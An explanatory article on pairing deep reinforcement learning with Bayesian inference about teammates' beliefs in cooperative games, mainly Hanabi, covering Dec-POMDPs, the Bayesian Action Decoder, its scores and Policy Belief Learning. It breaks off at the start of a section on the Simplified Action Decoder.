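# Combining deep reinforcement learning with Bayesian reasoning about other agents' beliefs

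## Why an agent needs beliefs about its teammates

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, gradually changing its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions. When each agent in a team sees only part of the situation, a teammate's action often carries information about the rest. An agent can extract that information with Bayesian inference, a standard method for revising a prior probability after an observation. Since 2018, researchers have combined deep reinforcement learning with Bayesian inference in several ways, and have run most of the experiments on the card game Hanabi.

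In Hanabi, players can see every hand except their own. Suppose that, early in a two-player game, a partner points to one of the other player's cards and says it is red. The card could still be any rank from 1 to 5, and since no red card has been played yet, only a 1 would be safe to play. The partner could see the whole card and chose to use one of a limited number of hints on it now, but what that suggests about the rank depends on the partner's habits. If the partner usually points out cards that are ready to play, the card is probably a 1 and the player should play it. If the partner usually points out cards worth keeping, it is probably higher and the player should hold on to it.

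### The rules and the two ways of scoring

Hanabi became a standard test for learning agents after Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed it as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) and released free software for running it. Up to five people can play, but much of the research uses two players.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5. The two players hold five cards each, and the team tries to build a pile in each colour from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight hint tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points to all of the partner's cards that have it. Discarding removes a card from the game and returns one token. A played card scores a point if it is the next card for its colour. Otherwise, it goes to the discard pile and the team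 loses one of its three lives. Completing a pile also returns a token. After playing or discarding, the player draws a new card. The game ends when all five piles are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when both players have had one more turn after someone draws the last card. The maximum score is 25.

Some cards are irreplaceable. Each colour has only one 5, and a team that throws away both green 2s can never play the green 3, 4 or 5. So a partner may have good reason to point out a card that the player should keep.

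Researchers have scored lost games in two ways. Under the published rules, a team that loses its third life scores zero, but much of the early research let the team keep the points it had made. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports that its agent averages 24.174 points if it keeps its points and 23.917 if it loses them. FireFlower, a hand-coded program used for comparison, drops from 23.37 to 22.56. These gaps are large for the field, since the strongest two-player agents compared soon afterwards in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) are within 0.2 points of each other. The strict count is also a little unfair to an agent trained under the lenient rule, because its training did not teach it to protect the last life.

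### Grounded information and convention

Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed piles (completing the fifth ends the game). The literal content of 29 hints is too little to identify all 25 cards the team wants to play, each with a colour and a rank, so players have to infer the rest from their teammates' choice of hint.

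Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish two levels of meaning in a hint. Grounded information is what follows from the rules and the observations alone, regardless of who acted or why. When the partner hints "red", the player learns that this card is red and the other four are not, and would learn the same if the partner had chosen the hint at random. A convention is a meaning that partners attach to an action beyond its grounded information, such as taking "red" to mean that the card should be played.

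Some conventions are close to common sense, and people use them in their first game without agreeing on them beforehand. In one position that Bard and colleagues work through, a player learns that a card is red and can guess that it is a playable 1. The partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it, particularly when the hint could have told another teammate about a useful blue 1. The player can also consider why the partner named the colour when the rank would have been clearer, perhaps because the rank would also have picked out a second 1 that is currently useless.

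Other conventions are arbitrary. For the agent that Foerster and colleagues trained, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the partner's newest card was playable, whatever its colour. The partner played that card next in more than 80% of cases. Nobody could guess this code from the rules, but it is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn.

By default, Bard and colleagues' software gives each agent all the facts that past hints have directly established about its cards, including what the cards are not. The agent therefore does not have to remember old hints, and mostly has to learn how to choose informative actions and interpret those of other agents.

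### The team as a mathematical problem

The usual model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states with starting probabilities, sets of actions and observations for each agent, and three functions. The transition function $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the probability of the next state $s'$ after the agents take the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$. The observation function gives the probability of what each agent then sees, and the reward function $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ gives the whole team a single reward. A horizon or a discount factor limits how far ahead rewards count. In Hanabi, the state includes the order of the deck and both hands, an agent observes the table and its partner's hand, and the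 team earns a point for each card it plays correctly.

No agent sees the state. Agent $i$ must choose its actions using only its action-observation history $\tau^i$, which is everything it has seen and done so far. A policy $\pi^i(a \mid \tau^i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and a joint policy is one policy for each agent. Policies that use only the latest observation are simpler, but Amato warns that they can be arbitrarily worse.

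The number of possible observation histories grows quickly with the number of time steps. With two actions, two observations and four time steps, an agent has 15 possible histories, and so $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ deterministic policies. Two such agents have just over a billion joint policies. Finding the best joint policy is in general NEXP-complete, which essentially means that the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. For a single agent with partial observations, it grows only singly exponentially.

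Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network, with no guarantee that the result is optimal. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of its observations in a vector of numbers called the hidden state, and computes its next action from it. In theory, a perfect summary for a lone agent contains a belief, which is a probability distribution over what the agent cannot see, given its history. Training can in principle make the hidden state carry the same information. The belief is then implicit, which means that it cannot be read off as probabilities, and it is not guaranteed to be accurate. An explicit belief is one that the system computes or predicts as a probability distribution.

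Most of this work relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training the agents may share anything, including private cards and network weights, but afterwards each acts only on its own history. Foerster and colleagues point out that every agent in a team trained together can therefore know every other agent's policy.

### Bayes' rule for a teammate's action

Let $\tau$ stand for the complete record of a game so far, hidden cards included. Agent $i$ knows only $\tau^i$ and holds a belief $P(\tau \mid \tau^i)$ over the records that are compatible with it. Then teammate $j$ takes the action $a^j$. In the form that Hu and Foerster give, the updated belief is

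$$P(\tau \mid \tau^i, a^j) = \frac{\pi^j(a^j \mid \tau^j)\, P(\tau \mid \tau^i)}{\sum_{\tilde{\tau}} \pi^j(a^j \mid \tilde{\tau}^j)\, P(\tilde{\tau} \mid \tau^i)}.$$

Here $\tau^j$ is the history that the teammate would have if $\tau$ were the true record, and $\tilde{\tau}^j$ is its history under the alternative record $\tilde{\tau}$. For each candidate record, the agent works out what the teammate would have seen and how likely the teammate would then have been to act as it did. Records that make the action likely gain probability. The teammate's policy $\pi^j$ appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so the agent cannot compute these probabilities without it.

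Invented numbers for the red card show how much depends on that policy. Suppose the player can see no other red card anywhere. Three of the ten red cards in the deck are 1s, so the grounded probability of a 1 is 0.3. Suppose also that the partner is a prompter, who gives this hint with probability 0.8 when the card is a 1 and with probability 0.1 when it is anything else. Then

$$P(1 \mid \text{hint}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.31} \approx 0.77.$$

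Swapping the 0.8 and the 0.1 describes a saver, a partner who uses colour hints for cards worth keeping. The probability of a 1 then falls to $0.03/0.59$, about 0.05. If the partner hints without regard to rank, the probability stays at 0.3. A player who assumes the wrong one of these three policies will lose a life or keep a card that should have been played.

The same dependence runs through the prior, because the belief before the hint already rests on a reading of all earlier actions. As Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, put it, the value of playing on from a given history is undefined until one specifies which policy led there. They also write down the belief that remains when an agent refuses to interpret its partner at all, the grounded belief

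$$\mathcal{B}_G(\tau \mid \tau^i) = \frac{P(\tau) \prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tilde{\tau}} P(\tilde{\tau}) \prod_t P(o^i_t \mid \tilde{\tau})},$$

where $o^i_t$ is what agent $i$ observed at step $t$. The policy has dropped out, and with it everything that conventions could convey. For the red card this is the 0.3.

Inference is sharpest when the teammate's policy is deterministic. Each likelihood is then 1 or 0, and the update rules out every record in which the teammate would have done something else. In principle, using deterministic policies need not reduce the team's return, since every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic.

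### What the partner sees, and who the partner is

In the calculation with a known partner, the player is uncertain about one thing, the card. How the partner chooses hints is given. A stranger adds a separate uncertainty about the policy itself. If the player can list some candidate policies $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, or partner types, then Bayes' rule handles both together:

$$P(\tau, k \mid \tau^i, a^j) \propto \pi_k(a^j \mid \tau^j)\, P(\tau, k \mid \tau^i),$$

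with $k$ for the type. Suppose the player thinks the partner equally likely to be the prompter or the saver. The two readings of the hint cancel out, and the probability of a 1 comes back to exactly 0.3, as if the partner had hinted at random. The hint is wasted, apart from its grounded content. If the player takes the risk and the card does turn out to be a 1, the probability that the partner is a prompter rises to 0.89, and the next hint will be worth more. Agents that keep such a posterior over partner types can adapt to a partner during play, provided that the list contains something close to the partner's real policy.

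A program that wrongly assumes it knows its teammates' policy can make serious errors. SmartBot, a hand-coded Hanabi player, tracks what each action reveals by assuming that everyone at the table follows SmartBot's own rules. Bard and colleagues report that, with other partners, the program can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value, because no card is consistent with the play it has seen.

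Researchers separate the two situations by how they test. In self-play an agent trains or plays with copies of itself, so the partner's policy is its own. In cross-play they put together agents that trained separately. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, define the self-play return $J_{SP}(\pi)$ as the expected total reward when everyone follows the joint policy $\pi$. For two players and two joint policies, the cross-play return averages over the two possible seatings:

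$$J_{XP}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ J_{SP}(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J_{SP}(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2) \right],$$

where the upper index marks the seat. A common version, inter-seed cross-play, pairs runs of one algorithm that differ only in their random seed.

The two returns can differ even in a game with a single move. In an example from Forkel and colleagues, two agents simultaneously choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 whenever either of them chooses the third. Each self-play training run settles on one of the two conventions worth 2. The game favours neither, so about half of the runs settle on each, and random pairs from a large population average 0. Agents that always chose the third action would earn 1 with each other.

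Chess and Go programs don't have this problem. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, all equilibria (combinations of strategies where neither player gains by changing only their own) are interchangeable, so a program that finds any of them is guaranteed a minimum average result against any opponent. In a cooperative game, how well a policy does depends on the teammate's policy. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) considered what learning rule developers should all use if they build agents independently and those agents must cooperate the first time they meet. This goal is called zero-shot coordination, and researchers usually measure it with cross-play scores.

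### Beliefs about beliefs

Sometimes a player also has to reason about a teammate's beliefs. Experienced Hanabi players do this in a tactic called the finesse, which takes at least three people. Player A tells player C that one of C's cards is a 2. The card is a red 2, which can't be played until someone plays the red 1. A white 2 would be playable, though, so C will assume the card is white. Player B, whose turn comes before C's, sees the red 2 and foresees the mistake. The only sensible explanation for A's hint is that B holds the red 1 and should play it now. B plays it, which makes C's card playable, so one hint token gets two cards played. To do this, B had to reason about what A expected B to conclude from C's mistaken belief.

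When the teammate's policy is a fixed and known function of its history, the agent can get the action probabilities for the update above by feeding each candidate history into that function. This becomes harder when agents compute explicit beliefs and use them as inputs to their policies, because $i$ must then work out $j$'s belief to predict $j$'s action. That belief depends on how $j$ interpreted $i$'s earlier actions, which depended on what $j$ thought $i$ believed, which depended on what $i$ thought $j$ believed, and so on with no natural end.

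*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) introduces the interactive POMDP, which keeps the regress of beliefs about beliefs. Each agent holds beliefs about the physical state and about models of the other agent, which may include the other agent's own beliefs. It updates all of these by Bayes' rule. With infinite nesting, a computation can approach the solution only in the limit, so the paper also defines finitely nested versions. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise in the environment. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models of the other agent, and so on. Finite nesting makes the problem computable, but two level-2 agents will each wrongly treat the other as a level-1 reasoner.

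People seem to manage with only a few levels of beliefs about beliefs, as Hu and colleagues note in *Off-Belief Learning*. Foerster and colleagues judge that computing every level is often intractable for machines. They avoid it by using a public belief, which is the belief of an imaginary observer who sees only what everyone sees, so it is the same for all agents. Hu and Foerster instead leave the inference to a recurrent network, though they concede that the network is unlikely to recover exact beliefs.

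### The case against the network alone

Whether that inexactness matters is the main point of dispute. The argument that a network trained on reward needs help rests on four claims.

1. Exploration noise hides what actions mean. A learning agent has to try random actions in order to find good ones, and a teammate can infer little from an action that may have been random.
2. Useful conventions are hard to discover. A signal earns nothing until the partner responds to it, and the partner has no reason to respond until someone uses the signal consistently.
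3. Reward alone trains poor internal beliefs. The team's score is a weak and indirect guide to what a particular hint implied about a particular card, so the belief inside the hidden state can remain crude.
4. Self-play yields conventions that strangers cannot read. Separately trained teams give different meanings to the same action, and nothing in their training penalises them for it.

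## 2018: the Bayesian Action Decoder

In November 2018, Foerster and colleagues released the Bayesian Action Decoder (BAD), the first deep reinforcement learning agent to set the record score in two-player Hanabi. A neural network chooses the moves, and an explicit Bayesian calculation infers what each move has revealed. This design removes the exploration noise that hides what actions mean. It also gives the network a belief, so the network doesn't have to learn to form one from the reward. All agents in a team must run the same network, so BAD does not help an agent play with unfamiliar partners.

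### Learning to signal without beliefs

Two years earlier, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had trained agents to invent codes without computing any beliefs. At each step, an agent takes an action and can also send a short message. The message does not directly affect the environment or the reward (game theorists call this cheap talk), and it has no meaning at the start of training.

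Their first method, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), treats the message as one more action. A recurrent network estimates the future reward for each possible message, and the agent usually sends the one with the highest estimate. The sender learns about its messages only through the team's reward.

Differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL) makes more use of centralised training. During training, the sender's network passes a real number directly to the receiver's network, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in the message would have changed the receiver's error and adjust the sender accordingly. Added noise pushes the numbers towards two well-separated values. After training, the agent sends a 1 if its number is positive and a 0 otherwise.

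In one test, based on a riddle, a warden brings a randomly chosen prisoner each day into a room with a light switch, the prisoners' only means of communication. A prisoner in the room may announce that everyone has now visited it. The team earns 1 if this is true and loses 1 if false. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. With four, RIAL agents that each had their own network did no better than agents that could not communicate, and DIAL agents that shared one network did best. In a harder task, two agents each saw a picture of a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. DIAL found a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn.

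Foerster, Assael and colleagues explain the failure with a simple game in which the reward is +1 or −1, depending on a bit that only the sender sees, a bit that only the receiver sees and the receiver's action. Until the receiver responds to messages, the average reward after every message is zero, which gives RIAL no basis for preferring one message to another and makes a convention hard to discover. The correction that DIAL sends back depends on the receiver's own bit and action, so it does not average out to zero.

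DIAL's solution does not carry over to Hanabi, which has no separate message channel. Every signal is a move that uses up a hint token or a card, and corrections cannot be passed back through a game move during training. A closer precedent is *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), by the same group, which includes a riddle about prisoners who must guess the colours of their own hats. Recurrent networks did well on it with 3 to 20 agents, provided training moved gradually from easier to harder versions. Foerster (2018) points out in a doctoral thesis, *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, that neither RIAL nor DIAL reasons directly about what other agents believe.

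When BAD appeared, the best published score for a learned Hanabi player was about 9 points below BAD's 24.174. A few months later, Bard and colleagues reported stronger results for learned players, which Hu and Foerster list under the strict count. Rainbow, a network without memory, averaged 20.64 with two players and finished 2.5% of its games with a perfect score. ACHA, a recurrent agent trained on 20 billion steps, averaged 22.73 and finished 15.1% of its games with a perfect score. The hand-coded FireFlower averages about the same as ACHA but gets a perfect score in more than half of its games.

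### A coordinator who sees only public facts

BAD's main idea comes from control theory, which covers systems such as sensor networks and smart grids where several controllers act on different information. *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) credits Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis with the common-information approach to these problems, and mentions earlier variants for special cases, such as controllers that share their data periodically. Their 2012 paper, *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing*, gives the general version.

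Nayyar and colleagues model a group of controllers that each have some private data and can all read a shared memory. They imagine a coordinator that reads only the shared memory. Because the right action depends on private data the coordinator can't see, it gives each controller a prescription, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible value of that controller's private data. The controller then takes the action assigned to the data it actually has. Foerster and colleagues call such a rule a partial policy.

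Nayyar and colleagues prove that every strategy for the original team corresponds to a strategy for the coordinator with the same expected cost, and vice versa, so introducing the coordinator doesn't change what the team can achieve. Nobody has to play the coordinator, because its choices depend only on information that all the controllers share, so each controller can compute the same prescriptions itself.

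This avoids the nested beliefs about beliefs that interactive POMDPs maintain. The coordinator's belief is a distribution over the state and everyone's private data, given the shared memory and the past prescriptions. Every agent knows both, so none has to guess the coordinator's belief. An agent's private information still affects its action, because it determines which action the rule prescribes.

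The reformulation can also shorten the search for a good strategy. Nayyar and colleagues give an example with two controllers who both see one common bit, each see one private bit, and each choose between two actions. A strategy assigns an action to each of the four combinations of bits, so each controller has $2^4 = 16$ possible strategies, and the pair has 256. For a given value of the common bit, the coordinator has only four possible prescriptions for each controller, or 16 pairs. It can solve the two values separately, which makes 32 pairs to check.

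The drawback is that the coordinator may have to choose among a great many rules. In two-player Hanabi, a player has 20 possible actions (five cards to play, five to discard and ten hints), and its private observation is the partner's hand. There are about nine million possible five-card hands, counting the order of the cards, so there are about 20 to the power of nine million partial policies. Nayyar and colleagues' exact procedure for finding the best one is infeasible at that size.

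### A network that chooses rules

BAD trains a network to act as the coordinator. Foerster and colleagues divide the facts of the game into public features $f^{\text{pub}}$, such as the cards on the table, and private features $f^{\text{pri}}$, such as the players' hands. Agent $a$ sees the part $f^a$ of $f^{\text{pri}}$. The public belief at step $t$, $\mathcal{B}_t$, is a distribution over the private features.

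The network takes three inputs: the public belief, the public features and one possible private observation. It outputs a probability for each action. If one holds the public inputs fixed and feeds in every possible private observation in turn, the network describes a complete rule, although one that still contains chance. BAD treats the choices for different observations as independent, so the probability of a particular partial policy $\hat\pi$ is the product

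$$\pi_{\text{BAD}}(\hat\pi \mid \mathcal{B}_t, f^{\text{pub}}) = \prod_{f^a} \pi_{\text{BAD}}(\hat\pi(f^a) \mid \mathcal{B}_t, f^{\text{pub}}, f^a).$$

The program runs the network only on the hands it needs, so it never has to write out the nine million lines of a Hanabi rule.

The independence causes a problem early in training. Suppose training has not yet favored either of two codes, one that uses action A for one card and action C for another, and one that does the opposite. The network then gives A and C equal probability for both cards, so half of the rules it draws assign the same action to both cards and therefore cannot distinguish them.

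The agents turn the probabilities into a deterministic rule using a random seed that they agreed on before the game. The seed fixes which action the rule assigns to each possible observation. Because all agents have the same seed, network and public belief, they all draw the same $\hat\pi$. The rule changes randomly from one game to the next, which lets the team try out new behaviour, but on each turn the teammates know exactly which rule the acting agent is following. Exploration therefore doesn't make the agent's action any less informative.

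The acting agent then looks up its own observation and takes the action $u = \hat\pi(f^a)$. Everybody sees $u$, and everybody updates the public belief:

$$P(f^a \mid u, \mathcal{B}_t, f^{\text{pub}}, \hat\pi) \propto \mathbb{1}[\hat\pi(f^a) = u]\; P(f^a \mid \mathcal{B}_t, f^{\text{pub}}).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The update therefore discards every private observation for which the rule would have produced a different action, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In Hanabi the acting player's private observation is the partner's hand, so the partner can learn something about their own cards from each move.

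Foerster and colleagues call the resulting process the public belief MDP (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent sees the full state). Its state is the public belief together with the public features, its actions are partial policies, and its reward is the average over the hands that the public belief allows. The next state depends on the whole partial policy, including what it would have done with hands the partner does not hold. A partial policy that gives different actions to different hands leads to a sharper belief, and training can reward the network for choosing such a policy.

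### Two cards and three actions

Foerster and colleagues first tested an exact version on a very small game. Each of two players receives card 1 or 2 with equal probability and sees only that card. Player 1 picks action A, B or C. Player 2 sees this choice and then also picks A, B or C.

If player 1 chooses B, the team earns 8 when player 2 also chooses B and 4 otherwise, whatever the cards. If player 1 chooses A or C, the team earns 10 if player 2 answers A when the two cards match or C when they differ, and nothing otherwise. The one exception is that when player 1 holds card 2 and player 2 holds card 1, C from player 1 always earns nothing.

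Two players who always choose B earn 8 without communicating. To do better, player 2 has to know player 1's card, and only player 1's action can reveal it. The table shows the results of four of player 1's nine possible partial policies when player 2 responds as well as possible. The belief starts at 0.5.

| Player 1's rule | Action that player 2 sees | Probability that player 1 holds card 1 | Average payoff |
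|---|---|---|---|
| C with card 1, A with card 2 | C or A | 1 after C, 0 after A | 10 |
| A with card 1, C with card 2 | A or C | 1 after A, 0 after C | 7.5 |
| always A | A | 0.5 | 5 |
| always B | B | 0.5 | 8 |

If player 1 follows the first rule and player 2 sees A, card 1 gets weight $0 \times 0.5 = 0$, because player 1 would have played C with it. Card 2 gets $1 \times 0.5$, which becomes 1 after rescaling. Player 2 then plays C if its own card is 1 and A if its own card is 2, and earns 10 either way. Under "always B", both of player 1's possible cards keep their weight of 0.5, so player 2 learns nothing. The action A indicates card 2 under the first rule and card 1 under the second, and gives no information under the third.

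An ordinary learning agent can easily settle for the payoff of 8. While player 2 still acts at random, B earns player 1 an average of $(4+8+4)/3 \approx 5.3$, and A earns 3.3. C earns 3.3 with card 1 and 1.7 with card 2. Player 1 therefore learns to choose B before player 2 has any reason to respond to A or C.

BAD clearly outscored a standard policy gradient method, which makes actions more likely when a higher reward follows them. Foerster and colleagues also tried reinforcing the whole rule instead of only the action taken, but this added little. The game illustrates BAD better than it shows that beliefs are necessary, because Hu and Foerster later found that simple Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated rewards and has no explicit beliefs, matches BAD's average of about 9.5.

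### Approximating the belief in Hanabi

At the start of a two-player game of Hanabi, there are about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ possible pairs of hands, too many for an exact belief. BAD instead keeps a separate distribution for each of the ten card positions. Each distribution covers the 25 kinds of card and the possibility that the position is empty, as can happen at the end of the game, for a total of 260 numbers. The approximation treats the cards as nearly independent, although they are not. For example, if one player holds the only green 5, nobody else does.

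Foerster and colleagues build up the belief in three versions. V0 uses only card counts and hints. If $C(f)$ is the number of copies of card $f$ that have not yet appeared on the table, and $\text{HM}(f[i])$ is 1 when the hints allow position $i$ to hold $f$ and 0 when they don't, then

$$B^0(f[i]) \propto C(f) \times \text{HM}(f[i]).$$

V0 looks at each position in isolation. Suppose hints have shown that one of a player's cards is the green 5. V0 still gives some probability to the green 5 for a card that the player drew later. V1 corrects this by subtracting, for each position, the copies that the other positions probably hold:

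$$B^{k+1}(f[i]) \propto \Big(C(f) - \sum_{j \neq i} B^k(f[j])\Big) \times \text{HM}(f[i]).$$

The program repeats this step, because each correction changes the probabilities that the next one uses. V1 is still a grounded belief.

V2 adds information from the partner's choices. For each position and each kind of card, BAD keeps a likelihood $\mathcal{L}$, which measures how well that card fits all the actions so far. It updates this number by sampling. For example, suppose a player hints "red" and BAD has to update its belief about the partner's newest card. It draws 3,000 possible hands from the current belief and uses the network and the seed to determine what the player would have done with each. If 100 of these hands have a green 1 as the newest card and 80 of them lead to the hint "red", the likelihood of a green 1 is multiplied by 0.8. If only 5 of the 100 hands with a green 4 there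 lead to the same hint, the likelihood of a green 4 is multiplied by 0.05. The hint has therefore made the green 1 sixteen times as probable relative to the green 4, even though the player named neither card.

The program puts $\mathcal{L}$ into the V1 formula as a third factor. V2 is 99% this result and 1% V1, a mixture that Foerster and colleagues use for stability. Because V1 keeps every card that the hints and counts allow, the mixture also prevents a sampling error from ruling out the true card completely.

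These steps require a lot of computation. Because BAD samples each card separately, some of the hands it draws are impossible (two green 5s, for instance), so in training it draws 15,000 hands per update to obtain 3,000 legal ones. Over 16.3 billion training steps, that comes to tens of trillions of network evaluations. In the final tests, BAD used 20,000 hands per update.

### The scores

Foerster and colleagues compared BAD with two agents that use an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. The two agents were identical except that one received the V0 belief as input and the other received V1. The LSTM could learn to interpret the partner's choices through its hidden state, but it had no explicit calculation for doing so. BAD's network has no memory because the public belief serves that purpose.

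These are the two-player results when teams keep their points after losing the third life, over 100,000 games for the learned agents:

| Agent | Training steps (billions) | Average score | Perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-coded) | – | 23.09 | 29.5% |
| FireFlower (hand-coded) | – | 23.37 | 52.6% |
| LSTM with V0 belief | 20.2 | 23.622 | 36.5% |
| LSTM with V1 belief | 21.1 | 23.919 | 47.5% |
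| BAD | 16.3 | 24.174 | 58.6% |

The differences look small because the scores are already near the maximum. Players who cheat by looking at their own cards average about 24.9 at best, since some deals are close to impossible. BAD closes about a quarter of the gap between the better LSTM's score and that figure.

Foerster and colleagues measured the cross entropy between each belief and the true hand during BAD's games to find out how much the players learn from each other's choices. Cross entropy is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the belief gives to the true card, so lower is better. V1 was somewhat better than V0, and V2 was much better than both. By this measure, roughly 40% of the players' information about their cards came from conventions.

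All the strongest agents that Foerster and colleagues examined used hints of two colours to mark the partner's newest card as playable, as BAD did with "red" and "yellow". The other colours had different uses. After a hint of "white" or "blue", the partner discarded its newest card in more than 25% of cases. Sometimes an agent tried to play an unplayable card to give its partner information.

David Wu, who wrote FireFlower, found a subtler convention in some of the games. BAD's players discard their newest card by default, so a partner who sees a 5 or the last useful copy of a card in that position has to give a hint immediately to protect it. The agents do this so reliably that the player can infer from any other action that the newest card is safe to discard. This works because the player knows exactly what rule the partner follows, and therefore what the partner would have done if the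 player's hand were different. The inference no longer holds when the player has another card that everyone knows to be useless, because the default discard changes.

Wu thought the early game was excellent and more efficient than natural human conventions. The endgame was weaker. In one game that was close to a perfect score, a player wasted a turn on a hint that mainly made its partner's belief less accurate, and the partner then discarded a useful 4. Wu suspected that training had not corrected such mistakes because they barely lowered the average score. Unlike later programs, BAD also does not search ahead during play.

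### Where the extra points came from

The two LSTM agents differ only in their belief input, so better tracking of grounded information accounts for the V1 agent's gain of 0.297 points and 11 percentage points of perfect games over the V0 agent. Neither V0 nor V1 includes any inference about the partner. BAD scored 0.255 points higher than the V1 agent, and its share of perfect games was 11 percentage points higher.

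That second step adds the Bayesian belief, but it also makes the agent explore with shared rules instead of private random actions and uses a different network without memory. The gain may have come from the belief or from the cleaner exploration. Testing an agent that explored through shared rules but left the belief to an LSTM, or one that had the explicit belief and ordinary exploration noise, would help separate the two. Foerster and colleagues conclude that explicit beliefs do better than the implicit beliefs of recurrent networks, but their experiment supports this only for the combination of changes.

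The 40% figure is limited in a similar way, because it describes BAD's beliefs in games between BAD agents, which developed their conventions together with this method of decoding them. Foerster and colleagues did not measure how much an LSTM agent's hidden state encodes about its cards. The LSTM agents may have inferred a good deal from their own conventions, and their scores suggest that they did, since both beat the hand-coded programs on average.

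The reported scores also come from unusually good agents. Each training run used a population of 30 agents in which weaker agents periodically copied the weights and settings of stronger ones. Foerster and colleagues then played 10,000 games with every agent, chose the best and tested it again on 100,000 new games. The second test prevents luck in the first from inflating the score. The standard error is very small, at 0.004, but it measures only the luck of the deal, so it can't be used to predict the score of another training run. Hu and Foerster raised this problem a year later, when they returned to recurrent networks, along with the computation needed for sampling and the use of expert knowledge about the game.

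### What BAD needs from the game

Some parts of BAD would work in many team tasks. The public belief, the network over partial policies, the shared seed and the filtering update require only that the agents share some information and see one another's actions. Foerster and colleagues wrote other parts specifically for Hanabi. The program contains the composition of the deck, a formula for what hints rule out, and a correction that relies on knowing the number of copies of each card. A task without such rules would need another way to calculate the belief before taking actions into account. Foerster and colleagues suggested that a network might learn this calculation.

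The method also depends on how much information the agents share. In Hanabi, everyone sees every move, and only the hands are private. When agents share less, the coordinator knows less, and each rule has to cover more private information. With no common information at all, Nayyar and colleagues' prescriptions are as large as complete strategies, so the reformulation doesn't make the problem any smaller. Poker programs had already combined beliefs over all possible hands with rules covering those hands, but they could enumerate the hands and update the beliefs exactly.

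BAD also needs a partner that runs the same network with the same seed. With any other partner, its update would rule out the wrong hands, as happens to SmartBot. Foerster and colleagues hoped to extend the work to human partners, but they tested BAD only in two-player games with a copy of itself.

### Learning the belief instead

Policy Belief Learning, which first circulated in 2018, uses a network to learn the belief from data. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2020) describe the method in full in *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*. The belief network predicts the partner's private information from the public history, including the partner's actions. The policy network uses that prediction and the agent's own observation to choose an action.

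Training alternates between the belief network and the policy network. The agents play with the current policy and record the true private information, which is available during centralised training. The belief network learns to predict this information, and then the policy network trains with the new belief network. As the policy improves, the beliefs become out of date, so the cycle repeats. Unlike BAD, this approach needs no formula for the rules of the game. It also doesn't need to know what the partner would have done with every possible hand, because the belief network learns from recorded games.

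To help conventions get started, Tian and colleagues pay an agent an additional reward for being informative. If $x$ is the agent's private information, $b^*(x)$ the highest probability that the partner has given to $x$ so far, and $b_{t+1}(x)$ the probability after the agent's latest action, the reward comes to

$$r_c = \log \frac{b_{t+1}(x)}{b^*(x)}.$$

In the two-card game, an action that moves the partner's belief from 0.5 to 1 earns a bonus of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and an action that leaves it at 0.5 earns none. A weight sets how much the bonus counts relative to the game's reward. The bonus rewards a signal even before the partner has learned to use it, which is the stage where RIAL got stuck. But it does not remove exploration noise, because each agent still samples its actions privately.

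On the two-card game, Policy Belief Learning did about as well as BAD. Tian and colleagues then applied it to bidding in bridge, where two partners took turns bidding to describe their hands while their opponents always passed. They compared the full method with versions that had parts removed, averaging over six training runs and 30,000 test deals. An agent that ignored its partner learned faster at first, but the full method overtook it after about 400 training iterations. The version with a belief network but no bonus for informative actions ended up between the two. A version that trained the belief network only once also fell short of the full method, as expected if a belief is accurate only for the policy that produced its data. Tian and colleagues did not test the method on Hanabi, so it cannot be compared with BAD on that game.

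## 2019: recurrent networks that learn the inference themselves

BAD set its record with an explicit belief, but it needed tens of trillions of network evaluations and formulas written for one card game. A year later, Hu and Foerster introduced the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), which leaves the interpretation of a partner's actions to a recurrent network rather than calculating what they imply, and changes what the network sees during training. Hu and Foerster used Bayes' rule to work out why random exploration makes actions hard to interpret.

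### How exploration blurs a belief

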